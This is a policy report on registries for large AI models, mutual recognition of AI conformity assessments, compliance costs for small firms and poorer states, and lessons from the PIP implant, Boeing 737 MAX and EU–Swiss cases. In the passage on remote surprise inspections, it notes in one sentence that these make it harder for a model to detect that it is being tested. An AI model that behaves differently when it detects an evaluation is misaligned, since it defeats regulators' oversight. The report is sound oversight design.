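In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed something more detailed in an essay, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers would give their government confidential information about large models, and unregistered models would lose their legal market. Hadfield then co-wrote the 2024 report with McKernon and colleagues, in collaboration with the other two, and it works the idea out in detail. A developer would have to register a model before public release if the model met any one of these conditions:

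- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- at least 10^23 operations, if its training data or demonstrated abilities concern nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or self-improvement and replication

The conditions overlap, but each can cover a model that the others miss. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10^14 tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations. That is below the 10^26 limit for computing power, but the model would still qualify because of its data. The condition on dangerous abilities may now be the broadest and, if applied strictly, could cover far more models than the computing limit. The report aimed to exclude every model released before 2024, but many models exceed 10^23 operations, and by late 2026 even cheap open ones were helping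 attackers.

Developers would file each model's size, computing power, data sources, general architecture, hardware and security measures, and how they monitor the model after release. They would also share the results of any evaluations they had run, but would not have to run particular tests. A developer that failed to register could face a fine based on its turnover. The main sanction is commercial, because businesses would have to check that the frontier models they use are registered or face fines themselves.

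McKernon and colleagues also suggest that one country could accept registration in another as meeting its own reporting rules. This would be one of the easier forms of mutual recognition, since the second country would be accepting facts rather than a judgement about safety. The second country would still need access to the confidential part of the file, which the first may have promised not to share. Coalition members should therefore agree on sharing rules before they collect any information.

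### The repository promised in Paris

Model registries of this kind rely on what developers report. The signatories of the Paris Declaration also promised to publish "non-sensitive findings" from evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, according to the text from the Government of the Netherlands. The repository could include test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

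In a post that Stanciuc quotes, President Macron described the aim as independent and public evaluation, but the declaration promises less. It does not define "non-sensitive", so a developer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. It names no host or budget for the repository, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had started building it. The signatories had had only a month, so this is weak evidence about whether they will build it.

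They could begin with a rule to publish the fact that a test took place, with its date, subject and model version, even when the result is secret. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a developer had run twenty tests and published the results of only five. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes the declaration mentions, would be a natural host for the registry. Its July guidance already lists most of the settings each entry should include, whereas the Hiroshima reports mainly describe how companies manage risk.

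### One database or several

The EU can run a central database because the Commission has legal authority in every member state. A coalition of the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan would have no such authority. McKernon and colleagues prefer national registries because fines and bans on unregistered models require state power.

The four members could keep separate registries but publish the same basic fields in the same format, with one search page for all of them. To avoid conflicting entries, the registry where a provider first files would hold the main record, and the others would add only their own decisions. A breach of one registry would also expose less data than a breach of a single central one. However, a fault or delay in one country's registry would affect everyone who relies on its records.

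How much a registry should publish depends on the system. McKernon and colleagues would let the public check only whether a model is registered, because the rest of the file could reveal a developer's methods or help an attacker. That is reasonable for a frontier model, but secrecy would do more harm than good for a hiring tool, since a rejected applicant needs to know who made the tool and where to complain.

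Registries can avoid storing the most dangerous material. A laboratory could keep its full report on a model's hacking ability and enter only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. A partner government could later check the report against that code.

Checking every field in the registry would be too expensive, but showing who supplied each one would cost almost nothing. Providers can describe a system's purpose and the countries where it is sold, while test results should come directly from the laboratory, much as certifiers supply the records in CertSearch. Readers would then know which information comes only from the provider.

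### Identifying a model that changes every week

GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty by 2024. A full filing for every version would overwhelm both developers and officials, so the report borrows a solution from drug regulation. The US FDA lets a company register different strengths of one drug together, but requires a separate entry if the drug enters the body in another way.

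An AI developer would register a family of models and file in full only when a new version exceeded the family's most capable member by, for example, 20 per cent in size, computing power or training data. If the largest version had used 2 × 10^26 operations, the developer would only have to name a new version that used 2.3 × 10^26, but would have to file in full for one that used 2.5 × 10^26.

Each new version should be compared with the last version the developer filed in full. Otherwise the developer could release five versions without filing again, each using 15 per cent more computing power than the one before, and the fifth would use about twice as much as the filed version (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01).

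Size is also a poor guide to what has changed, because a developer can alter a model's behaviour with a small amount of extra training, new tools or weaker safeguards. An identifier should therefore combine the model's family, its version, and a fingerprint of the model file and its settings. Anyone can check the fingerprint of a model with open weights, but customers who use a model over the internet cannot. The provider would have to send them the identifier with each answer, and inspectors would have to check occasionally that it was correct.

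A registry need not require a new assessment for every new fingerprint. In the EU, the provider must register any substantial modification, but a year of small updates can add up to a substantial one. To catch this, the registry could require a short standard test every few months. If the result changed by more than an agreed margin, the provider would have to repeat the full assessment.

### Recording refusals and withdrawals

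A registry that lists only successes is misleading. If a laboratory refuses to certify a system, regulators and other laboratories should see the refusal and the reason immediately, partly because the provider may apply to another laboratory. But a refusal may result from a missing document, and publishing it at once could ruin a small firm. The public should see a refusal only if the reason concerns safety, and only after the provider has lost or abandoned its appeal.

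Withdrawn systems should stay in the registry, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever made the decision. An employer needs to know whether a provider retired an old version because few people used it or because it discriminated against women. Open-weight models need their own status, because a developer can stop offering a model but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

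### A sample record

Suppose Canada and the EU have linked their registries by 2028, and the Toronto company files its hiring tool in Canada on 10 January.

| Field | Entry | Who enters it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CA-00417, version 4.2 | Canadian registry | Everyone |
| Fingerprint | Code calculated from the model and its settings | Provider | Everyone |
| Provider | The Toronto company | Provider | Everyone |
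| Emergency contact | A named employee | Provider | Regulators |
| Purpose | Ranking job applicants | Provider | Everyone |
| Countries of sale | Canada, France | Provider | Everyone |
| Basis for sale in the EU | Provider's own assessment | Provider | Everyone |
| Bias test | Selected 30% of men and 27% of women | Laboratory | Everyone |
| Full test report | Fingerprint; the laboratory keeps the report | Laboratory | Everyone can see the code, regulators can request the report |
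| Status | Filed, not approved; provider to confirm by 10 April | Canadian registry | Everyone |

The registry issues the identifier automatically as soon as the form is complete. A week later the laboratory adds its result, which shows that the tool selects women at 90 per cent of the rate for men. In February the company changes the tool's screen layout. The model and its settings stay the same, so the fingerprint does not change and the company has nothing to file.

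In March the company retrains the model. This changes the fingerprint, so the company has to open an entry for version 5.0. The test field in the new entry is empty because the earlier result applies only to version 4.2. The company assesses the new version itself, as EU law allows, and French employers start using it. In May a laboratory enters a new result showing that the tool now selects 30 per cent of men but only 21 per cent of women, so a woman's chance of being selected is 70 per cent of a man's.

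French officials investigate and suspend version 5.0 on 2 June. The registry alerts Canada the same day. Canada doesn't have to follow the French decision, but its officials can request the report and contact the company within hours. On 20 June the company withdraws version 5.0 everywhere, and the status changes to "withdrawn by provider after regulatory action". Employers go back to version 4.2, whose fingerprint still matches the one in its January test. The entry for version 5.0 remains, so a buyer in Japan can find out what happened.

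### How registries fail

Entries go out of date when nobody has a reason to correct them. McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm their entries twice a year, since quarterly reports would put constant pressure on companies and annual ones would be too old. But if a model changes every week, an entry updated every 26 weeks is about thirteen versions behind on average. Filing version numbers automatically would solve most of this problem. The registry should also mark an entry as "unconfirmed" when a provider misses a deadline, so that readers don't take the missed update as a sign that all is well.

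False or missing filings are harder to deal with. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results on a government website within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only about 41 per cent had done so on time, and the FDA had not yet fined anyone. The EU could have similar trouble with enforcement, since only nine of its 27 member states had fully designated their AI Act authorities by June 2026, according to Forkast.

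Fines alone will not deter small firms. Suppose a firm with a turnover of two million euros could save 30,000 euros by falsely claiming to have assessed a system. The AI Act caps a small firm's fine for such a breach at 3 per cent of its turnover, which here is 60,000 euros. If officials check one filing in twenty and always catch a false one, the expected fine is 3,000 euros, a tenth of the saving. They would have to check half of all filings for the expected fine to equal the saving. Losing access to the market is a stronger deterrent, so officials should check filings at random and be ready to suspend sales.

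A leak can cause more harm than a missing entry. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, which had collected them to protect national security. A registry of frontier models might contain the locations of computing centres, security arrangements and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Its designers should include a field only if they can name a decision that an official would use it to make.

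Buyers may also mistake registration for approval. The FDA has long had to warn that registering a factory or listing a medical device does not amount to FDA approval, because sellers display official-looking registration certificates. McKernon and colleagues want registration to involve no safety standards, yet they suggest a logo or "stamp of approval" that developers could display, which would make this mistake more likely. A model that had failed every safety test could carry the logo as long as its developer had reported the failures, so the label should say "filed, not approved".

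### Whether registration becomes licensing

Critics of registries worry that a duty to inform the government will turn into a duty to ask its permission. The 2024 proposal gives them some grounds. It rejects licensing for now and denies that a registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but it also lists licences, compulsory off-switches and limits on access among the policies that a registry would make possible. Since businesses could not use an unregistered model, an official could block a model by taking months to process its registration. China's rules moved in this direction within two years. Companies at first had to file their algorithms after launch, and later had to get chatbots cleared before launching them.

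Supporters reply that regulators cannot oversee models they don't know about. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals, officials need to know quickly who developed it, which products run on it and whom to contact. Most countries require companies to register before they trade, and few people think this means needing permission to have a business idea. McKernon and colleagues add that early information lets governments take light measures before a problem calls for stricter rules.

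The reply is convincing for products on the market, and the law can limit the danger that critics describe. Registration should take effect as soon as the developer submits a complete form. Officials who want to stop a release should have to use a separate power, give reasons and face an appeal. A legislature could still create licences later, but it would have to do so openly.

The case for registering models only before public release is less convincing for the most advanced ones, because a developer can use a model internally for months without an entry. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm during that time, but chose the later date to spare developers and officials extra work. Registration at the start of training would close the gap, but it would also let officials object before the model exists, which is much closer to licensing. A reasonable compromise would be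 to require a short notice when training begins but give officials no power to delay the training. The notice could give the developer's name, a contact and the planned computing power, and the full filing could wait until release.

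## Lowering the cost of entry for small firms and poorer states

A registry entry costs a firm little, but the tests, audits and documents that support it cost about the same whether the firm has ten customers or ten million. In the earlier example, a firm in five markets that recognise the common part of one another's assessments pays 66,000 euros. That is 6.6 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that earns 1 million euros, and less than 0.01 per cent for one that earns 1 billion. If the smaller firm normally makes a 10 per cent profit, it would spend about two-thirds of a year's profit on the assessments.

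Fixed costs also affect which markets a firm enters. Suppose the Toronto company expects a first-year profit of 15,000 euros in a small country, before compliance costs. A separate assessment costing 30,000 euros would turn that into a loss of 15,000. If the country recognises the common part, the company pays only 9,000 euros and keeps 6,000. A competitor that expects to make 500,000 euros in the same country will enter either way. Without recognition, buyers in small and poor countries are therefore the most likely to end up with a few large suppliers.

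Recognition removes only the repeated costs, such as a second audit or a second round of test fees. The firm still pays for its first assessment, for staff who can write the documentation, and for monitoring and retesting after updates. Even with full recognition, the small firm's first assessment would cost 3 per cent of its revenue. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool gains even less, because most of its cost is staff time.

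### What the EU offers small firms

The AI Act requires assessment fees for small and medium-sized firms to fall in proportion to their size, market and similar factors, according to *Article 62* on the European Commission's site. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) gives an idea of what this means in practice. BSI was not yet a notified body when it published the list, and the prices are for systems that need an outside assessor, such as some face-recognition systems.

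Suppose a firm needs four days of auditing for its quality management system and the minimum of three days for its technical documentation. The bill, before discounts, would be:

- application: 6,535 euros
- quality management audit: 4 × 2,390 = 9,560 euros
- review of documentation: 3 × 4,356 = 13,068 euros
- annual management fee, lowest tier: 2,720 euros

The total is 31,883 euros before BSI's discounts, which are 20 per cent for micro firms, 15 per cent for small ones and 10 per cent for medium ones. A micro firm with revenue of 500,000 euros would pay about 25,500 euros, or 5.1 per cent of its revenue. A medium firm with revenue of 40 million euros would pay about 28,700 euros, or 0.07 per cent. Even with the discounts, the fee is far from proportional to a firm's size. BSI could hardly offer much larger discounts on its own, since its auditors spend as many days on a small firm's file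 as on a similar file from a larger one. Larger discounts would need public money or higher prices for other customers.

In July 2026 the European Union also let slightly larger firms, called "small mid-caps", file the simplified technical documentation already available to small and medium-sized firms. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026) gives the Commission's thresholds for a mid-cap as 750 employees and either 150 million euros in turnover or 129 million in assets. The Commission must produce a form for the simplified documentation, though the law sets no deadline, and notified bodies must accept it. The form must cover the same subjects as the full documentation, so it should save writing time without hiding anything from the assessor.

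The simplified quality management system was at first only for micro firms but is now open to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises. A start-up could therefore lose this option if a large technology company buys a quarter of its shares.

Mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches, their limit used to be the higher of 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, and it is now the lower of the two. The maximum for a mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros has therefore dropped from 15 million to 3 million euros. The lower fines don't reduce the cost of compliance.

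### What sandboxes have achieved

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm develops and tests a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites studies of financial technology suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. However, a World Bank report warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

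Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox, in which authorities trained participants, helped them adapt their systems and then checked the systems against the AI Act. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026) reports that 44 applications were received and 11 systems completed the programme. Sandboxes of this size can do little directly for the thousands of small firms that build AI products, since even if each of the 27 member states took a dozen systems a year, the total would be 324.

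The sandbox's most useful product is probably its set of 16 free compliance guides, which AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, announced in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). Any firm can use the guides, including those that Spain turned away from the sandbox.

Other countries have been slower. Marcelin reports that Spain had the only working AI sandbox in the EU in August 2025, and that 16 member states had not announced any plans. The 2026 amendments gave member states an extra year, until August 2027. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

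Under the Commission's draft rules, small firms would take part in a sandbox free of charge, but the report they receive at the end would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, as Digital Policy Alert notes. The Toronto company would still have to complete its own assessment, and small firms with an office or branch in the EU would get priority over it. A coalition could reserve some places for firms from other members, or at least let them reuse test evidence from one member's sandbox in another's.

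### Free standards, tools and templates

Free access to standards saves a firm little money compared with the cost of an assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, so a firm that needs ten such documents would spend about 2,000 francs on them, while an assessment might cost 30,000 euros. Free access matters more to people who haven't yet decided whether to spend anything, such as two founders with an idea or an official in Freetown who is drafting a law. The European standards body ETSI already provides its standards for free.

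Governments also provide free software for testing. In 2024, Britain's AISI released Inspect, a program that runs sets of tasks on a model and scores the answers. Singapore's Project Moonshot combines standard tests with tools for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Both are open source. A firm still has to pay for the model's answers and for someone who understands the results. If 1,000 test questions cost two cents each and an engineer paid 400 euros a day needs ten days to set up the test and interpret the results, the firm pays 20 euros for the answers and 4,000 euros for the engineer.

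The larger benefit of shared software is that a regulator can use it to rerun a small firm's test instead of commissioning a new test. But a fault in the software affects everyone who uses it, so regulators should occasionally check important results with different software.

Templates save firms time working out what an official wants to read. The EU's AI Office has to provide them for subjects that the member states' AI board requests. A completed example would help even more, because a founder could see how much detail is enough.

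Firms can also reuse evidence from earlier audits. BSI considers an existing accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when deciding how many days an assessment needs. If this halved the four-day audit in the example, the firm would save 4,780 euros before any discount. That saving alone would be a poor reason to buy the certificate, but it would help a firm that already has one.

### One audit for five regulators

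The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) shows the benefits and limits of shared audits for small firms. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run it. A manufacturer pays one of 15 approved auditing organisations for a single audit against ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, and the national rules of the members where it sells. DNV's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists five sets of national rules that an audit can cover.

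The regulators receive the same report but use it differently. The table draws mainly on officials' presentations at a March 2026 workshop, including *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026).

| Regulator | Use of the report |
|---|---|
| Australia | Evidence when it decides whether to authorise a device |
| Brazil | Basis for the manufacturing certificate that higher-risk devices need |
| Canada | Compulsory for all but the lowest-risk devices |
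| Japan | Can reduce on-site inspections |
| United States | Can replace routine inspections, and in some cases help to lift an import alert |
| South Korea (affiliate) | Can replace a site visit with a review of documents |

South Korea sensibly stops relying on the report and sends its own officials to the factory if the audit found one fault of the most serious grade or two of the next grade down. In 2025 manufacturers submitted 54 MDSAP reports or certificates there, and 40 of them replaced an initial site visit.

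A review midway through the pilot identified low participation by manufacturers as the main challenge, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The number of sites then rose from 793 at the end of 2017 to 4,705 at the end of 2019. Abdoo (2022), in *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum*, credits part of the programme's growth to Canada, which made the audits compulsory in 2019. Growth has been much slower since then, with 7,646 sites by March 2026. The convenience of a single audit was apparently not enough to bring in most manufacturers until a country with a sizeable market required it.

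In a Japanese survey from 2024, 85 per cent of respondents said the programme had reduced their on-site audits, but only 67.5 per cent saw a cost benefit. At least 17.5 per cent therefore reported fewer audits but no savings. One likely reason is that, as Emergo by UL explains, the single audit is longer because it has to cover every member country where the firm sells. The survey results don't include the number of respondents, and firms that had given up on the programme probably weren't among them.

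A manufacturer that sells only in Canada pays for the joint audit programme but saves nothing on foreign audits, because it needs none. The same would happen to a small AI firm with one foreign market if a coalition made a joint audit compulsory. The coalition should let such a firm choose a cheaper national audit until it enters a second member's market.

The programme also has a large gap because the EU is only an observer, so a manufacturer that passes the single audit still needs a separate European assessment. Even willing regulators can have conflicting audit schedules. South Korea's periodic audits did not line up with MDSAP's main audits, so officials now let firms combine the Korean audits with the programme's yearly check-ups. An AI coalition could avoid this by agreeing on the same audit cycle from the start.

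### What taking part costs a state

States have fixed costs too. Canada gave its AI safety institute 50 million Canadian dollars for its first five years, or 10 million a year, which is about 0.0003 per cent of Canada's annual output. The same institute would cost Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration alongside Canada, roughly 0.1 per cent of its output, about 300 times Canada's share. It would also compete with hospitals and schools for money, and with foreign technology companies for staff.

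An accreditation body is cheaper, but it needs trained assessors and regular evaluation by its foreign peers even if the country has few laboratories. Neighbouring countries can share one. The Southern African Development Community's accreditation service, based in Botswana, works for more than a dozen countries, most of which would struggle to find enough work for a body of their own.

Membership fees are only a small part of the cost of a seat on a standards committee. Suppose an expert spends 40 days a year on one committee at 300 euros a day, and attends two meetings abroad at 3,000 euros each. The country pays 18,000 euros a year, or 90,000 for five committees. During those days, the ministry may also be without one of its few people who understand AI. Remote meetings and travel grants would help, and several countries could share an expert who reports to all of them.

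### Relying on another regulator's work

Reliance lets a regulator use a trusted regulator's work while making its own decision and remaining responsible for it. Medicines regulators have done this for years. Under a World Health Organization (WHO) procedure, a manufacturer can agree to share the WHO's full assessment reports on its medicine with a national regulator in confidence. The national regulator checks that the medicine is the same one, considers local matters such as labelling and storage in a hot climate, and aims to approve or reject it within 90 days.

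Kenya could treat a British evaluation of a frontier model in the same way. Its officials would compare the model's fingerprint with the one in the report, read the findings and run their own small test in Swahili. If a full evaluation costs 300,000 euros and the local test 20,000, Kenya saves 280,000 euros and still learns how the model behaves in Swahili, which the British report does not cover.

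Reliance doesn't need a treaty, and Kenya's regulator can apply it to one report and not the next. But it works only if Britain shares enough of the report for Kenyan officials to judge it. If Britain shared only the pass result, they would have no real decision to make. Kenya would also depend on tests that Britain chose with British risks in mind.

### Observer, accepting and issuing members

A coalition can let states choose how much responsibility to take on. The Common Criteria already distinguish countries that issue certificates from those that only accept them, and an observer tier would suit states that are not ready for either.

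| | Observer | Accepting member | Issuing member |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Attend meetings and read drafts | Use other members' reports in its own decisions | Also have its own laboratories' reports accepted abroad |
| What it needs | An official or two | Staff who can judge a report, and a law that lets them use it | Competent laboratories, accreditation and regular outside checks |
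| Main drawback | Saves nothing on testing | Depends on tests that others design | High fixed costs |

MDSAP's affiliates resemble accepting members. They use the audit reports, but the five full members govern the programme. Affiliates include Kenya, Mexico and South Africa, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. Malaysia's Medical Device Authority announced in *Recognition of the Medical Device Authority (MDA) as an Affiliate Member* that Malaysia joined in September 2025.

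For AI, accepting members should have more say than that. Otherwise poorer countries would get cheap access to tests that don't cover their languages and problems. Giving every member a vote on every test could slow the work, but accepting members could at least have the right to propose tests and get a written answer from the issuing members.

Observer status should be temporary for rich states. Britain and the EU are both MDSAP observers and can afford to do more. If the government of a large market can remain an observer indefinitely, it can follow the discussions while every foreign firm keeps paying for a separate audit there.

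### Whether strict standards protect large firms

Critics of demanding standards suspect that large firms support them because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Large firms do have this incentive. If a new requirement costs every firm 66,000 euros and drives out competitors whose customers would bring the market leader 1 million euros in profit, the leader gains even after paying to comply.

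Toys are an example of how this can happen without anyone planning it. After Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them for lead paint, the main American toy industry association supported compulsory testing. In 2008 Congress required testing by independent laboratories. Mattel then got approval to use its own laboratories, under safeguards for their independence, while small workshops that made wooden toys faced test fees that could exceed the profit on a whole batch. In 2011 Congress exempted very small makers from some of the outside tests, but not from those for lead paint.

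Evidence that this is happening with AI is harder to find. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026) presents the view of Salesforce, a large software company that contributed to the second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework. The title fits the critics' suspicion, but a common reporting template also saves work for smaller firms. Large AI companies have also opposed strict rules at least as often as they have supported them.

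A company's motives are a poor guide to whether a requirement is worthwhile, since even a self-interested company may lobby for a test that catches a real danger, such as lead paint. Standards committees could instead estimate what each requirement would cost a firm with ten employees, and check whether a cheaper method would find the same faults. Under the AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission is already supposed to assess small firms' certification costs regularly. Those figures would be more useful if the committees had them before finishing a draft.

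### Cheaper checks and weaker checks

Relief for small firms could let unsafe products through. A small firm can still pose a large risk, since ten people can build a hiring tool that ranks a million applicants. Relief should therefore be based on a firm's ability to pay, and its system should still be checked as thoroughly as the potential harm warrants.

Fee discounts meet this test if, like BSI's, they reduce the price and not the number of days. Free standards, open tools and templates also meet it, because they don't change the requirement. Reusing audit evidence is safe when the earlier auditor examined the same thing. The simplified quality management system is less certain to meet the test. The 2026 amendments require it to keep the same level of protection, but whether it does will depend on guidelines the Commission has yet to write.

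Marcelin warns that providers may choose the least strict sandbox if some countries' authorities have fewer resources than others. Faveri and colleagues see more consistent rules as a way to prevent this. Authorities could also exchange a few sandbox files each year and check whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

When firms have only one audit, fewer people might notice a fault. MDSAP's members compensate by checking the auditors, including watching three real audits before they approve an auditing organisation. They can also still inspect factories themselves. In Brazil, an urgent notice from an auditor can lead to an investigation, a suspension of the product or an inspection. If an AI coalition saved firms the cost of four repeat audits, it could spend a small part of that sum on surprise checks of the remaining audit.

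Firms must still pay for a first assessment under mutual recognition, and the most direct way to help them is a grant. Paying 80 per cent of a 30,000-euro assessment for 500 small firms a year would cost 12 million euros. If ten frontier developers split the cost equally, each would pay 1.2 million euros a year. The money should go through a public fund, so that no developer can decide which of its possible competitors gets help.

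## Preventing weak certification and surviving political disputes

When every member of a coalition accepts every other member's certificates, a firm needs to satisfy only one certifier, and it can look for the most lenient one. The coalition also has to survive disputes between its members, which can suddenly make sound certificates worthless.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Suppose ten certifiers each wrongly pass an unsafe system 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a firm with an unsafe system can secretly apply to one after another until one passes it, its chance of getting a certificate rises from 5 per cent with a single application to about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10), even though no certifier is corrupt or unusually careless. At 30,000 euros per application, the firm would spend about 240,000 euros on average, which a large company can easily afford.

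Disclosing refusals lowers the firm's chance of being certified despite a fault. If one refusal binds all ten certifiers until the firm fixes the fault, that chance falls back to 5 per cent. A softer rule would let the firm apply elsewhere but show the next certifier why the last one refused. If that cut the later certifiers' error rate to 1 per cent, the firm's chance would be about 13 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.99^9).

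Disclosure does not help against a certifier that is known to be lenient. If one of the ten certifiers passes 30 per cent of unsafe systems, the firm will apply there first and may never have a refusal to disclose.

The EU AI Act lets providers choose any notified body, with some exceptions for public authorities. *Annex VII*, on the European Commission's site, requires them to declare in writing that they have not lodged the same application with another body. Notified bodies must also tell each other about the certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45* sets out. A firm could still withdraw its application if its review is going badly, before there is a refusal to report. The EU's medical device rules close this gap by making notified bodies report withdrawn applications too. An AI coalition should require the same of laboratories in all its member countries.

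A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the firm. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, with factories that had to hire pollution auditors. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of random assignment alone.

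The EU now does something similar for a few AI systems. The July amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), make the AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The Commission gives the work to notified bodies and can take it away immediately if they do it badly. The notified body therefore has less reason to please the developer, even though the developer still pays.

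None of this affects the Toronto company's hiring tool in the EU, because the company does its own assessment. Only checks after sale can catch a company that assesses its own product too leniently.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for use in the body. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system, which helped PIP sell the implants throughout the EU. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the implants or PIP's business records. A German patient who sued TÜV argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone, according to the London barristers Brick Court Chambers.

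French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had them. PIP went into liquidation that year, and its founder later received a four-year prison sentence.

In 2013 the European Commission found that notified bodies interpreted their duties differently and recommended unannounced audits. Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies, published a method for deciding how often to conduct these audits, based on a device's risk and the results of earlier inspections. The EU's new medical device regulation later made unannounced audits compulsory.

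Compensation took much longer. A French court held TÜV liable in 2013, while German courts rejected similar claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the French decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices and records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

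In 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women (Reuters, *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*, 2021). TÜV's lawyer suggested that the women were pursuing the company because it was solvent (Euronews, 2021). The complaint has some force, since PIP, the implant maker, committed the fraud, but TÜV had a way to check the silicone and the patients did not.

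AI regulators can carry out surprise inspections remotely by opening an ordinary customer account, rerunning the tests and comparing the results with the certificate. This would catch a developer that sent the laboratory a safer version than the one it sells. It also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Outside testers still cannot see how a company trained its model or what it uses internally, so inspectors also need a right to examine records.

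Liability gives certifiers a financial reason to audit more carefully. Suppose 10,000 euros of extra auditing reduces the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The certifier gains from the extra auditing only if it expects a disaster to cost it more than 10 million euros. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that thirteen PIP victims won an average of 16,555 euros each. At that rate, 2,700 claims would cost about 45 million euros.

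The threat of being sued is weaker when payment comes thirteen years later and depends on which country's courts hear the case. A mutual recognition agreement should therefore state where victims can sue a foreign certifier and how much insurance the certifier must carry. But if the required cover is too high, small certifiers will leave the market and the rest will charge small firms more.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

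Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The model's flight software could push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor, and pilots knew little about the software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, with Boeing employees doing much of the work on the agency's behalf. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change.

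Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, had relied heavily on the FAA. Its head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

The agreement did not stop other regulators from acting in an emergency. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later, before the FAA. But they could have acted after the first crash, more than four months earlier. An internal FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. An emergency power is of little use to a regulator that does not know about the danger, so AI regulators should have the right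 to see one another's risk analyses after a serious incident.

EASA spent more than 20 months on its own assessment before it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in January 2021. It reviewed all the critical systems, not just the software behind the crashes, which annoyed Boeing and some American officials, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021).

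EASA still worked with the FAA afterwards, but decided to examine safety-critical systems on new aircraft itself. AIN reports that this applied to aircraft first certified in Brazil and Canada as well as the United States. The FAA's failure therefore also reduced EASA's trust in the Brazilian and Canadian authorities. Travel Weekly reports that Ky warned the extra scrutiny would delay certification.

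EASA could take over the review because it still had engineers and test pilots who knew how to do it. An AI regulator that accepts every foreign report will eventually lose that ability. If it receives 20 reports a year and a full evaluation costs 300,000 euros, repeating two of the evaluations would cost 600,000 euros, compared with 6 million for all 20. The smaller sum is a reasonable price for keeping a competent team and discouraging careless work abroad.

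Governments could also misuse emergency suspensions to protect their own companies. A coalition could let any member suspend a system immediately but require that member to share its evidence within, say, ten days. The suspension would end after 60 days unless the member confirmed it with a full decision. These limits would make it harder to present a trade measure as a safety measure, though they would not stop a determined government.

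### The lapse between the EU and Switzerland

On 26 May 2021, the EU and Switzerland stopped recognising each other's medical device certificates under their mutual recognition agreement, although nobody had found anything wrong with the certificates. The agreement depended on the two sides having equivalent rules, and a new EU regulation on devices took full effect that day. According to the European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), the EU would not fully update the agreement without a broader treaty on Switzerland's place in the EU's single market. The two sides had been negotiating that treaty since 2014, and it also covered unrelated matters such as state aid. Switzerland abandoned the talks on the day recognition lapsed.

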